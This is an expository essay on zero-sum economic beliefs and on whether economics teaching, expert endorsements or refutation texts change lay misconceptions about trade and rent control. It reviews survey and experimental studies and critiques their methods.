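Each trader does better by working the longer day, whatever the other does, so both work twelve hours and end up with $26, although they could have had $34. If both believe that a man who gets ahead will be bewitched, they may close after eight hours and be better off. The belief can spread only if people who hold it mostly deal with each other, because a believer who competes with a non-believer gets just $24. Bergeron and colleagues write in their abstract that such beliefs also reduce long-run growth, since people who avoid getting ahead produce less.

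The researchers surveyed 200 people in Kananga in 2015 and another 1,000 in 2019. They asked directly whether one person's earnings, profits, power or happiness come at the expense of others. People who thought so were more envious, more likely to believe in witchcraft, and poorer. Because the researchers measured zero-sum belief and envy separately, their findings partly answer the critics who called Foster's argument circular. Zero-sum beliefs were also stronger among people who had a history of poor employment or came from villages with little rain.

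The researchers invited people from the first sample to a laboratory experiment and gave them different sums of money. In some groups, the sums depended on how each person ranked in a task, so only one could get the largest. In others, the sums were random, and everybody could get the largest. Participants could then pay to destroy some of another player's money. They were more likely to do this to players who had received more, but only in the ranked groups.

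Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause than any of the surveys. But it shows only that a contest can provoke spite within an hour, not that the participants came to believe that wealth in general is fixed. The groups also differed in more than the scarcity of the prize, since people may resent someone who beat them more than someone who was lucky.

Bergeron and colleagues found similar correlations in international surveys. People with zero-sum views were more doubtful that hard work brings success, had lower incomes and were less happy. The researchers use people's answers to measure how zero-sum their surroundings are. This assumes a lot, because an unhappy person may see contests that a happier person in the same surroundings would not.

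### A reasonable response or a universal trait

Chinoy and colleagues think zero-sum beliefs are often a reasonable response to what people and their families have lived through. In the American Economic Association's *How a win–lose mindset affects political and policy preferences* (2026), Sahil Chinoy says "a bit more empathy would go a long way" and objects to dismissing such thinking as irrational.

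The argument is good when the experience is informative. A child in a stagnant economy sees few examples of everyone getting richer together, and someone whose grandparents lived under segregation knows that one group can hold another back for its own benefit. The argument works less well for families that rose. The survey asked how a family's income compared with other people's, and a family can move up in that comparison only if others move down. Someone whose family passed its neighbours hasn't learned from this whether the neighbours also became richer, but does have a motive to believe that the family's success harmed nobody.

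Someone who grew up in a slump may have good reasons to think that trade makes one country poorer, and still be wrong about a trade of cars for wheat.

The survey fits poorly with the strongest version of the claim that untrained people naturally see the economy as zero-sum. The average American was neutral, and the most attentive half of the sample leaned slightly against that view, with an average of 0.47. Rubin could answer that most respondents have had some schooling and have lived with economic growth all their lives, and he thinks people learn from both. Boyer and Petersen could answer that they always expected circumstances to adjust an evolved tendency, and that asking about trade with a rival country would have drawn more agreement than asking about trade in general.

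The results also do not establish Foster's explanation as the main one. Economic growth during childhood has the effect he would have predicted, but the effect is so small that people who grew up in booming and stagnant economies hold much the same range of beliefs. And because all these respondents were adults or nearly so, it is unclear from their answers whether people start life with a zero-sum view and lose it as they see others prosper, or start without one and acquire it when they see others fail.

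## Whether teaching changes these beliefs

Newcomb saw the public's beliefs as a problem of education, and some simple comparisons seem to support him. In the 1996 survey, educated Americans agreed with economists more often than others with the same income. *Preconceptions of Principles Students* (Bice, Curtis and colleagues, 2014) describes a Gallup poll that asked 300 college seniors 15 very basic economic questions. Those who had taken an economics course got 62% right, and the others got 48%.

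But people choose what to study, and those who choose economics may have thought differently beforehand. The average opinion in a class can even change without any student changing his mind. Suppose 100 students start a degree in economics, and 60 of them think that buyers and sellers both gain. If 30 of the 40 doubters drop out, 60 of the remaining 70 hold that belief, so agreement rises from 60% to 86%.

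A lesson may also change what people think a rent cap does without changing whether they want one, and they may have forgotten what they learned by the following year.

### Selection and training

Goossens and Méon (2015), in *The Belief that Market Transactions Are Mutually Beneficial*, asked students in Brussels about the central idea of folk economics: whether, in general, two people who exchange something for money do so because it makes them both better off. Students answered on a scale from 1 (total agreement) to 7 (total disagreement). Belgian secondary schools do not teach economics, so the answers from the first two weeks of university show what students thought before they studied it.

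| Average answer | First two weeks | End of first year | Final year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2.82 | 2.97 | 2.62 |
| Business | 2.93 | 2.93 | – |
| Law | 3.03 | 2.95 | 3.25 |
| Psychology | 3.06 | 3.47 | 3.60 |
| Social sciences | 3.25 | 3.26 | – |

Economics students already agreed more than most others when they arrived. By the final year they agreed slightly more, but the change was barely significant and disappeared once Goossens and Méon took account of age and sex. Psychology students moved more than twice as far in the opposite direction. This shift accounts for most of the growth in the gap between the two groups, which reached almost a full point. Someone who compared only graduates might therefore wrongly credit the gap to economics teaching.

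The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not follow individual students over time. Instead, they compared first-years with final-year students from earlier intakes. Only 54 final-year psychology students took part, compared with 231 first-years. Some of the changes may therefore come from students dropping out, as in the example above.

Every average is below the midpoint of 4, so even the beginners leaned towards thinking that both sides gain. However, Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996) wrote in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation* that, in their experience as teachers, most students arrive "believing that every market transaction creates a winner and a loser". Their students were American, but most of the Americans who judged the sale of Sally's shirt thought that both sides gained, as the Belgians did.

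Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer (2025), in *Changing Minds*, did much better at separating selection from training, because they followed the same people through college. About 300,000 students at 477 American colleges answered one survey when they entered, between 1990 and 2015, and another when they graduated. These are the shares who agreed with two statements about policy:

| Statement and field of study | At entry | At graduation |
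|---|---|---|
| The wealthy should pay a larger share of taxes: business and economics | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| The same: natural sciences | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| A national health care plan is needed: business and economics | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| The same: natural sciences | 66.0% | 69.2% |

On taxes, the two groups were 10 points apart at entry and 15 or 16 at graduation, so about two-thirds of the final gap existed before they were taught. On health care, the gap grew from 3 points to 12.

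Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer then compared students who entered college with similar politics, life goals and plans for what to study, but ended up in different fields. Studying business or economics instead of a natural science shifted students' views by 0.18 standard deviations against higher taxes on the wealthy, and by the same amount against national health care.

Some unmeasured trait could still have affected both a student's choice of subject and his later politics. The economists calculate that, to explain away the result, a trait that predicted final politics as well as starting politics did would have to be about 165 times better at predicting subject. That multiple is less reassuring than it sounds, because starting politics explains only 0.04% of the remaining variation in subject once the other controls are in place. A trait 165 times as strong would explain roughly 7%, and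 students' original plans explain 14%. Still, it is hard to think of a trait the survey missed that would predict final politics as well as starting politics does.

As a second test, the economists looked at colleges that suddenly expanded their business and economics programmes, sometimes after a large donation. Students who entered after an expansion were about 4 percentage points more likely to major in these subjects. The average graduate was 0.05 standard deviations further to the right, although new students' politics had not changed. If only the extra majors had moved, each would have had to shift by 1.25 standard deviations, about nine times the shift in general ideology in the main comparison. The economists suggest that other students also took more classes in the expanded subjects. The expansions may also have changed something else about the colleges.

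Students' classmates and expected earnings seemed to explain little of the change, so Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer conclude that teaching is the main cause. It is less clear that the teaching worked by correcting folk-economic beliefs. The researchers grouped economics students with business students, and the largest moves to the right in that group were among students of accounting and finance, who presumably hear less about comparative advantage than economics students do. Compared with natural science students, business and economics students also came to care more about being well off, by 0.32 standard deviations. The survey shows that their policy preferences changed, but not whether they had learned what a tax does to incentives.

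A German reform produced almost the reverse result. It made economics compulsory in the more academic secondary schools of the southwest. Kaiser and Oberrauch (2021), in *Economic education at the expense of indoctrination?*, compared the pupils affected with those in the year before, who did not have to take the subject. After one year, only pupils with high initial test scores knew more economics than they otherwise would have. After two years pupils at every level did, but their views on profit and the market mechanism had not changed. Oberrauch and Seeber (2022), in *The impact of mandatory economic education on adolescents’ attitudes*, also found no effect on attitudes to competition, but pupils affected by the reform expected more social responsibility from companies.

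School lessons may be too few to change anyone's politics, but university courses do not always change them either. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues studied four intermediate courses in microeconomics, the branch that deals with prices and markets, and found little effect on students' opinions about policy. The one exception is that the courses may have made students somewhat less opposed to very strict limits on immigration. We would expect the opposite if the courses had made students think like the economists of 1996, who were far less worried about immigration than the public.

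### What a first course leaves in place

Bice and colleagues surveyed about 1,800 students starting introductory courses at eight American institutions, from a community college to Dartmouth. More than half had taken some economics in high school. The students' views on trade were much like those of economists. Eighty percent said that trade aids or mostly aids the United States, and only 20% agreed that it is best seen as countries competing with each other. Yet 42% agreed that trade deficits are bad for the economy, and only 16% disagreed. Many seem to have accepted free trade while keeping the old view of the trade balance.

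They also got plain facts wrong. Their typical guesses were that the average American company makes a profit of 34% of its sales and that income per person, after inflation, had grown 18% since 1950. A teacher can correct these mistakes by looking up the figures, but correcting the belief about trade deficits takes an argument that students have to follow and remember.

Bice and colleagues questioned students only at the start, but they also report how much students usually learn. More than 3,000 students at over three dozen institutions took a standard 30-question test before and after an introductory course. Over the semester, average scores rose from 9.4 to 12.8 in microeconomics and from 9.8 to 14.2 in macroeconomics, so the average student still got more than half the questions wrong.

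Even students who do well in tests may not apply their learning elsewhere. Busom, Lopez-Mayan and Panadés surveyed first-year students in Spain at the start and end of an introductory course. The survey did not count towards their grades, so they had little reason to give the answer their teacher wanted. According to a lecturer's blog post, *Does studying economics overcome misperceptions?* (2018), 68% of the 596 students began the course believing that rent control would give more people access to housing, and the share was higher by the end. Students with high marks were no more likely than the others to give the textbook answer about rent control, the minimum wage or buying home-produced goods.

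These economics students resemble the students who had taken a physics course and still drew the ball following a curved path. They may use supply and demand when an exam question calls for it, but not when someone asks them about rents. Busom and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that a semester is too short, that students do too little work, and that they understand the models but don't believe them. The blog's author blames students who learn just enough to pass. Time alone does not seem to change these beliefs, because an earlier version of the study, *Student Preconceptions and Learning Economic Reasoning*, reports that many senior economics students also hold beliefs that a first course contradicts.

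The course probably did not cause the rise in support for the belief about rent control. The study had no comparison group, so the students could have been reacting to news about rents. Their answers about the minimum wage moved towards the textbook answer, but economists have become less sure of that answer since the 1990s, so the students' beliefs did not necessarily become more accurate.

### Telling people and refuting them

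The simplest way to correct people is to tell them what experts think. Sapienza and Zingales tried this with three of their statements. They simply asked one sample of Americans for their opinions, but first told another sample that "nearly all economic experts agree."

| Statement | Agreed, not told | Agreed, told |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than car standards | 23% | 26% |
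| NAFTA made Americans better off on average | 46% | 51% |
| Stock prices are hard to predict | 55% | 42% |

With about 1,000 households in each sample, the 3-point rise could easily be due to chance. The 13-point fall is too large to be chance, and it was a move away from the experts' view. The two samples answered in different waves of the survey, so events in between may have affected the results. Some people may also resent being told what experts think. Among the supporters of car standards who refused to switch to a tax, 14% said they did not trust experts.

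The test shows that an appeal to authority has little effect. It does not show what effect an explanation would have, because the people in the second sample were told the economists' views but not their reasons.

The economists Jordi Brandts, Isabel Busom and their co-authors compared two ways of explaining the evidence on rent control. One was a refutation text, a method borrowed from science teaching, which states the mistaken belief, says that it is mistaken, explains the evidence against it, and acknowledges why people hold it. The other was a plain text that gave the evidence without mentioning the mistaken belief.

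The plain text should be enough if Laughlin was right that the public merely lacks knowledge, but the text that confronts people's own theory should work better if Newcomb was right that they already have one.

The blog post *The persistence of economic misconceptions* (2021) describes their first two studies. In the first, a laboratory study, 180 people answered questions about rent control, read one of the two texts or neither, and answered again. The researchers repeated the questions several weeks later. Both texts moved opinion towards the experts' view by similar amounts. The second study compared three yearly groups of students on an economics course, more than 1,200 in all. The first group had an ordinary lecture and practice session on price controls, and the later two had one of the texts in the practice session.

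Brandts, Busom and colleagues (2022) report in *Pictures are worth many words* that students who read the refutation text changed their beliefs more than students who had only the ordinary teaching, and slightly more than those who read the plain text. These differences are uncertain because the groups took the course in different years (2015, 2017 and 2019) and lost different shares of their students. In both studies, more than half the participants kept the mistaken belief.

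Confronting the belief as well as explaining the evidence worked little or no better than explaining the evidence alone, which counts against Newcomb. But plain information did not change most people's minds, which Laughlin would not have expected. However, the laboratory study was too small to detect a modest difference between the texts, and a page or so of reading may be too little to make people give up a theory.

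Brandts and colleagues thought their texts might also have been too long, so they cut them by about half and also made the refutation into a slideshow video of 21 frames. They recruited 1,050 people of all ages online and showed each version to 350 of them. The video changed significantly more minds than the written refutation, mainly among people who had believed in rent control at the start. The written refutation again did no better than the plain text. People more inclined to reflect before answering responded more to all three versions.

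The comparison between the two texts is sounder than the one between text and video. Because they lacked money, the researchers tested the texts in 2020 and the video a year later, so assignment to text or video was not fully random. They used the same date in both years and considered conditions very similar. In a later overview, Brandts, Busom and Lopez-Mayan conclude that pictures work better than writing for some policies, including rent control.

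Everyone in the online experiment received an explanation. The experiment is therefore useful for comparing the three explanations, but it is a poor measure of each one's effect because people sometimes change their answers without being taught anything, as many did when Elmendorf and colleagues asked about housing supply. If a researcher selects people who answered wrongly and asks them again, some will answer correctly by chance.

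There is little evidence on how long corrections last. Brandts and colleagues went back to their laboratory participants after several weeks, which is much shorter than the time between elections. The German pupils kept learning for two years, and the American students' opinions had changed by graduation, but in both cases the teaching was still going on or had only just ended. None of these studies followed people for years after their last economics class, when they vote on rents and tariffs.

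### When the objection is about fairness

Someone can fully accept a correction and still keep the same policy preference. Parsons and Mamo (2017), in *The source and impact of student preconceptions in economics principles classes*, write that beginners see economic issues as "good, bad or should be". Newcomb had complained that educated men did the same, rejecting a fact because it ought to be different. But someone who says that a rent increase is wrong may not be rejecting any fact.

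Questionnaires often fail to separate beliefs about harm from judgements about fairness. Just over half the students in the study by Bice and colleagues agreed that charging different prices to different people is "unfair and harmful". A student who thinks a cinema's discount for pensioners is harmless but unfair has no good answer to choose. Teaching him that the discount fills empty seats would not give him a reason to think it fair.

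Economists and lay people also seem to weigh fairness differently. Goossens and Méon cite a 2009 study by Haferkamp and colleagues, which found that both groups judged labour market policies by fairness as well as efficiency, but that economists gave more weight to efficiency. The groups also disagreed about how fair and how efficient the policies were.

Suppose a voter scores a rent cap from −10 to 10. He gives it +6 for fairness, because it protects tenants, and +4 for its effect on housing, because he thinks it makes homes easier to find. If he weights the two equally, his overall score is +5. A lesson convinces him that the cap will reduce the number of flats, and he lowers his housing score to −4. His overall score is now +1, so he still supports the cap. An economist who agrees with him on both scores, but gives three-quarters of the weight to the effect on housing, scores the cap −1.5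 overall and opposes it.

In practice, the two scores are not entirely separate. The Brussels students also had to choose how to share out a limited supply of de-icing salt during a sudden cold spell. Those who doubted that both sides gain from a sale were less likely to choose raising the price and more likely to choose a lottery or let officials decide. Their view of exchange may have shaped their choice, or they may have disliked charging more in an emergency and concluded from this that sales benefit only one side. In the second case, a lesson about the gains from trade would not address the student's reason for holding the belief.

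The lesson could still change the voter's choice if another policy were available. Brandts and colleagues mention tax subsidies for poor households as an alternative to rent control. If he scores a subsidy at +6 for fairness and +2 for its effect on housing, it gets +4 overall. Before the lesson he preferred the cap, which he scored at +5. Afterwards he prefers the subsidy, although his idea of fairness has not changed and he would still vote for the cap if it were the only option.
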